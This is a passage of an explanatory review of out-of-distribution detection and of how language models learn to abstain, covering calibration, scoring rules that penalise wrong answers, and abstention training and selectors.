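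To test this, they blurred the main object in each picture and left the background sharp. Any feature that became less active must have been responding to the object. They then checked which features lowered the highest logit in pictures of new classes of objects. For the picture with the lowest score, about 83% of the drop came from features that normally respond to a known object and count in favour of its class.

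In an example from Dietterich's 2024 review, the network would still recognise an elephant with wings as an elephant, because the wings don't remove any elephant features. But an ordinary elephant behind a tree may seem novel because some of its features are hidden. *COSTARR* (2025) tries to detect unexpected extra features by using an image's original features as well as the weighted ones that make up the logit.

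Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) made a more general objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. (This is Yucen Lily Li of New York University, not the Li of the KWIK paper.) A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane a dog if the airplane happens to have the features that distinguish dogs from cats. Its confidence measures how clearly one known label beats the other, not whether either label fits, because nothing in training required the network to learn that.

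Conversely, a network may be unsure about a photograph even though it trained on similar ones. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, show several objects, which can make it unclear which label to give. When Li and colleagues used confidence-based detectors to separate these photographs from truly unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6. They also tested 14 networks with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, and the confidence-based detectors accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

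Feature distance can fail for a similar reason. In one experiment, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks classified them with 95% accuracy, but using Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The features that distinguish cats from vehicles also distinguish dogs from vehicles, so the dogs were almost exactly where the cats were in feature space.

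Li and colleagues built an "oracle" to find out how much of the problem lies in the features. It is a simple classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage a real detector never has. Even the oracle made mistakes on the harder image collections, and they call these errors irreducible. That is a little too strong, because the oracle can only draw a flat boundary between the two groups, and a more flexible classifier might do better.

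They also restricted the distance method to the directions in feature space that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images. This raised its AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for detecting one collection of unfamiliar images made the method worse at detecting others, so designers would have to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar images to expect. The electronic nose may have done well partly because it measured distance with only five features, which leaves little room for irrelevant ones.

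Dietterich's review expresses hope about foundation models, large networks that train on very broad data. An electric unicycle might still be new to such a network, but the network should have features that can represent it and distinguish it from known objects. Li and colleagues agree that scale helps, but found that it helps slowly. Even with features from a very large network trained on images from across the internet, the oracle's AUROC was more than five points short of perfect on the hard collection, and the best real detector did worse.

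Ensembles, groups of separately trained networks, may also help detect unfamiliar inputs, because their members may disagree about them. This resembles the KWIK learner, which declines to answer when its remaining hypotheses disagree. But as an ensemble trains on more cats and dogs, its members increasingly agree, and they may also agree on a wrong answer for an airplane. In an experiment with a related method, Li and colleagues found that more training data made detection worse.

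Adding an "anything else" class doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

### Modelling the inputs, or catching the errors

One reply is that a system needs a separate model of what its inputs normally look like. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, call uncertainty about this "domain uncertainty". They would multiply two probabilities,

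*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*),

where *p*(*x*) is how plausible the input is and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of a label given that input. An airplane could then get a low score even if the classifier were certain it was a dog.

They also proved that the uncertainty an ensemble's disagreement can express is at most the logarithm of the number of members. This limit matters for small ensembles, but with ten classes, ten members are enough to make it irrelevant.

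Aldomà and colleagues tested their proposal on a mixture of 80% familiar images and 20% house numbers. They removed the most doubtful images first and measured accuracy on the rest. Choosing which images to remove by an ensemble's disagreement worked worst, using the highest class probability worked better, and using an oracle with the true *p*(*x*) worked better still. No real system has that oracle, and they acknowledge that *p*(*x*) is very hard to learn for complex data such as images. The Outlier Exposure paper had already found that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles may assign a higher probability to house numbers than to the photographs.

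Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect *p*(*x*) would not be enough. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A correct model of the familiar inputs ranks −3 as stranger than 2, although −3 is much more likely to be familiar. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A detector that ranks larger numbers as stranger gets 0.92, but its designer must know that unfamiliar inputs tend to be larger.

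This agrees with *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, in which Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved that no detector is guaranteed to do better than chance without some assumption about which unfamiliar inputs matter. But they attribute the house-number problem to inaccurate estimates of *p*(*x*), so their explanation leaves more room for improvement than Li and colleagues' does.

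Another reply, from Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, is that if a detector is meant to catch a classifier's errors, researchers should test whether it does. They imagine a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. If it correctly labels an ape of a breed missing from its training data, there is no error to catch, but a standard test of out-of-distribution detection may still penalise the detector for accepting the picture. The same test rewards the detector for accepting a familiar bear that the classifier has mistaken for an ape.

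Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from several research fields by the error rate on the inputs the system still answers, averaged over all thresholds. Their tests included corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. The best method overall was the highest class probability, the score Hendrycks and Gimpel had used in 2016.

This result is most useful when the right answer is still one of the known labels. Li and colleagues would often prefer a system that reads a noisy image correctly to one that only flags it. They found that Outlier Exposure can reduce a network's accuracy on altered images of familiar things by over 10%. But when the network with the labels airplane, cat and truck sees a dog, every answer it can give is wrong. If it answers "cat" with high confidence, a confidence threshold will miss the error, however researchers score the test. Some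 recent work, which Ruggieri and Pugnana list under "unknown detection", therefore tries to reject ambiguous and novel inputs together.

### Three recent uses of the phrase

*Out of Distribution Detection*, an article from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, is subtitled "Knowing When AI Doesn't Know". It gives two examples of out-of-distribution inputs. In the first, a military surveillance system trained in the desert is moved to snowy mountains and mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones. In the second, a medical system encounters a new type of wound and confidently recommends the standard treatment. The surveillance system has a correct label available and might learn to cope with snow, but the medical system may have no suitable treatment among its options. An earlier talk from the same institute, *Knowing When You Don't Know* (Heim, 2022), used nearly the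 same phrase for a different subject, measuring uncertainty in machine-learning models.

A 2024 brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, equates "know what they don't know" with uncertainty quantification. Its examples include a chatbot that shows a confidence score next to each answer and a self-driving car that sounds an alarm in a situation it can't handle. The alarm may depend on recognising an unfamiliar scene, but the score could be useful even on ordinary questions.

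In their 2025 survey, Ruggieri and Pugnana apply the phrase to what a system does with a doubtful case. To defer to a human expert, the system must also estimate whether the expert is more likely to be right than it is. A model with a 90% chance of being right should still hand the case to a doctor with a 97% chance if asking has no downside, but a model with a 60% chance should answer if the doctor's chance is 50%.

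## Language models that say "I don't know" (2022–2026)

A detector of unfamiliar inputs needs some definition of what is familiar, which is hard to give for a language model because it learns by predicting the next word in text on almost every subject. Many of the model's errors are also on ordinary questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. People often write about birthdays, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would be unlikely to flag this question.

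Language model researchers therefore ask both whether an answer is true and whether the model will express doubt about it. Expressing doubt requires an internal signal that the answer is likely to be wrong. Any confidence the model reports has to match that signal. The model must also either answer or decline, and it may answer despite the signal or decline without it.

### Asking a model about its own answers

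In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), built at the AI company Anthropic. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both their accuracy and calibration.

Open-ended questions are harder because the right answer can be worded in many ways. A model may divide its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so a low probability for one wording doesn't mean the answer is wrong. Kadavath's team avoided this problem by having the model propose an answer and then asking it whether that answer was true. They called the probability it gave to "true" P(True). With a few worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was well calibrated.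 It separated right answers from wrong ones better if the model first saw several of its other attempts at the question.

The team also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. The researchers called the predicted probability P(IK), for "I know". A model trained on trivia could partly predict which maths and coding problems it would solve, but its probabilities for those problems were poorly calibrated. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document with relevant information, although the training questions had come without documents.

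P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's, which suggests the models have a little self-knowledge.

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) were more sceptical in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. They found that capable models can learn to predict other models' errors without access to those models' internals. Open models gave poorly calibrated numbers when simply asked for their confidence, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. This may be partly because the models imitate human writing, and most people are badly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks.

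"Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know" (2024) proposed grading a model's answers as right or wrong, then training the model to predict the grades. Training on a thousand graded answers was enough to beat the methods that relied on prompting. For open-ended questions, the training had to change the model's internal features, because a small network that only used the existing features did not do well enough.

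One of their comparisons again shows that calibration and ranking are separate. Penalising the model for drifting from its original predictions during this training reduced its average calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8%, but the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose only from 0.702 to 0.716.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) found that training on human preferences raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by an average of nine percentage points across four families of open models. The models' accuracy hardly changed, and neither did their ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Temperature scaling removed most of the added overconfidence, as Kadavath's team had found.

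### When the signal doesn't change the decision

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked at ten open models just before they began to answer, when a model has a score for every word it could write first. The researchers subtracted the highest score among words that begin a phrase like "I don't know" from the highest score among all other words. A positive result means the model leans towards answering, and this measure matched what the models went on to do about 98% of the time.

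Half the task was to spot unanswerable questions. These had no known answer, were about a passage that didn't contain the answer, or needed a document that the researchers had removed. The score difference separated these from answerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision whether to answer to about 5% of a typical model's components. Components in earlier layers tended to push towards answering, while those in later layers pushed against it, often too weakly. A small program that read the activity of these components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did.

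The researchers call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge, which slightly overstates the case. With an AUROC of 0.81, the scores for answerable and unanswerable questions overlap, so any cut-off produces some mistakes. But the small program's success suggests that the models had information they didn't use. Researchers still disagree about how common this is, and the full title of *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) includes the answer "Mostly Not".

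### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation of why models make things up, starting with the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate text. Suppose we mix true statements from that text with an equal number of random false ones, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. If the model puts 10% of the statements in the wrong pile, then about 20% or more of what it writes will be wrong. More exactly,

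error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − two corrections.

One correction is small when false statements far outnumber true ones, as with birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The other is small when the model's probabilities fit the training text well overall. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would fit that text very poorly.

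Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this effort. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so any guess that might be right scores better on average than "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average.

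Now suppose a wrong answer costs 3 points. The average score for answering becomes

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3 = 4*p* − 3.

This is above zero only if *p* is above 75%. At 60% confidence, answering loses 0.6 points on average. At 90%, it gains 0.6. To set the threshold at any other confidence *t*, the penalty should be *t*/(1 − *t*), which gives 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

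This is Chow's rule with outcomes scored in points. Kalai and colleagues add a proposal to state the threshold in each question's instructions in the mainstream tests that developers compete on. They think separate tests for hallucination will have little effect as long as the main ones reward guessing.

OpenAI's 2025 article *Why language models hallucinate*, which shares its title with the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns apply the penalties above.

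| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score per 100 questions, penalty 1 | Score per 100 questions, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy but makes almost three times as many errors. With either penalty, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores much higher, but a model that always declined to answer would score zero and beat both.

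OpenAI also cited its Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave. Under the version then in force, it was better to indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification than to confidently give information that might be wrong. OpenAI has since revised the document.

More recent figures suggest that high accuracy and frequent guessing still go together. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released by OpenAI in April 2026, got 57% of the questions right on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the company Artificial Analysis. This was the highest accuracy of any model at the time. But on questions beyond its knowledge, it was confidently wrong nearly nine times out of ten. If those are the 43% of questions it didn't get right, it answered about 38% of all questions wrongly and declined about 5%. Per 100 questions, it would then score about 19 points with a penalty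 of 1 point per wrong answer, and about −57 with a penalty of 3.

The same incentive can operate during training. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, points out that a model trained on maths problems and rewarded only for the right number is never rewarded for declining to answer. Ravikumar cites a benchmark study in which training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, though the figure comes from only two pairs of models.

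### Do models obey a stated rule?

Stating the threshold in the instructions helps only if models act on it. Moon tested this on 1,000 short factual questions with 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts used a later wording of the rule from Kalai and colleagues, in which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and declining earns *t*. The threshold is the same, since answering scores better on average than declining only when the model's chance of being right is above *t*. At a threshold of 75%, all 12 versions scored worse than they would have by always declining.

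On 500 of the questions, Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". This raised the average abstention rate at the 75% threshold from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had almost no effect, lowering the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change lowered the rate by 5.5 points, although a stricter threshold should make the models abstain more.

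A model that was less than 50% sure of every answer could decline every question at all of these thresholds and still follow the rule. To check whether so much doubt was justified, Moon used P(True), recalibrated on graded answers, to decide which answers to give. At the 50% threshold, this method gave answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right, so the models were declining many questions that were worth answering.

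Moon also tried giving the models the probability directly. A prompt might include a candidate answer and a statement that it was 80% likely to be correct. A model that follows the rule should then give the answer at a threshold of 50% but not at 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B, a larger model, reached 0.46 on a smaller set of questions, but its abstention rate on its own answers still hardly changed with the threshold.

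These models are small, and the strongest models seem to do better. Moon reports that in a later case study by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than they would have by always declining to answer.

### Training the model or adding a selector

If prompts don't work, developers can train the model to decline, or leave the model unchanged and use a separate selector to decide which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried both with Qwen3-14B. They scored answers by the same rule on a different scale. At a threshold of 85%, for example, a right answer earns 0.15, a wrong one loses 0.85, and declining earns 0.

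For the training route, they used reinforcement learning and rewarded the model according to this score. They ran each of four versions three times. For the selector, they collected 8,000 of the original model's answers to 2,000 questions, marked them right or wrong, and trained an adapted copy of the model to predict the marks. They compared both approaches with a simple filter based on the original model's calibrated P(True), using 2,000 new trivia questions from TriviaQA and thresholds of 65% and 85%.

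| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Score per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 |
| Best reinforcement-learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.9 |
| Calibrated P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.4 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.2 |

The selector did best, answering more questions than the filter and making fewer errors. Most of the extra answers came at the 85% threshold, where the filter answered two of the 2,000 questions.

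This doesn't show that selectors are better in general, because the reinforcement-learning runs used only 504 questions and their results varied a lot. Terven and colleagues also point to a weakness in such training. The model tries each question several times and learns from the differences between the scores. If every attempt is an answer, a higher threshold lowers all the scores by the same amount, so the differences stay the same. The model therefore learns directly about the threshold only if it sometimes declines to answer.

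In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what abstention training teaches. They pointed out that error rates are misleading when models answer different numbers of questions. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right isn't necessarily better at abstaining than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right, because the second might also reach 99% on its most confident 5%. So they adjusted each selector to answer the same share of questions as the trained model.

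The experiments used three open models and three sets of questions. TruthRL, a method that gives a reward of +1 for right answers, −1 for errors and 0 for abstentions, had an average error rate of 26.9%, compared with 31.3% for a selector on the original model. The two were equally good at choosing what to decline, since about 84% of the questions each declined were ones the original model had got wrong, so TruthRL's advantage came from answering better.

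Zhang and colleagues then trained the models only to answer correctly and added a selector that uses a model's internal activity to determine whether it answers. This combination's error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than that of three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. Moving the selector's threshold also changes how often the model answers, whereas retraining TruthRL with a different reward for abstaining made little difference.

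### When abstention doesn't carry over

A selector can fail on a new set of questions. Terven and colleagues applied theirs, without further training, to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. The selector answered 9.5% of them and got 43% of those wrong, for a score of −1.2 per 100 questions. That was better than the filter's −3.1 but worse than always declining, which scores zero. The automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong because it didn't recognise their wording. After the researchers corrected a sample of the grades, the score was −0.4, too close to zero to show whether the selector was better or worse than always declining.

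Moon found a similar problem with recalibrated P(True). After calibration on TriviaQA, it did worse on PopQA, whose questions range from famous subjects to obscure ones, than always declining would have at the 75% threshold. When calibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, it was too cautious but still did well at the 50% threshold. "Unfamiliar input" is hard to define for the language model itself, but a selector has a much narrower training distribution, and its confidence can be wrong outside it.

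### Honesty and knowledge

Kadavath and colleagues treated recognising one's own ignorance as a prerequisite for honesty. But a model is honest if it reports what it believes and how sure it is, so one that has learned a popular misconception from its training text and repeats it with confidence is honest but wrong. Comparing several of its answers won't reveal the error, because they will all agree.

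Training can even reward this kind of agreement. In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) had models invent tasks and judge eight times whether they could do each one. The reward was the share of judgements that agreed with the majority. It didn't depend on whether the judgements were true, so a model that misjudged a task the same way every time would get the full reward. The training still helped somewhat on an outside test of telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, where one model's score rose from 56 to 63 out of 100.

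"I don't know" is not always honest either. A model may decline because its developers have forbidden a topic, and Ravikumar distinguishes this from declining out of doubt. A model may also decline out of habit. Moon trained a model to answer only when its recalibrated P(True) was above a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, which was not used in training, the model answered 1% of questions. It answered more than 93% when Moon added the line "Keep your reply to a few words".

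The extra line contained no facts, so it did not justify more confidence in the model's answers. Kadavath's P(IK) also changed with the prompt, but it rose when the prompt included a relevant document, which is a good reason for more confidence.
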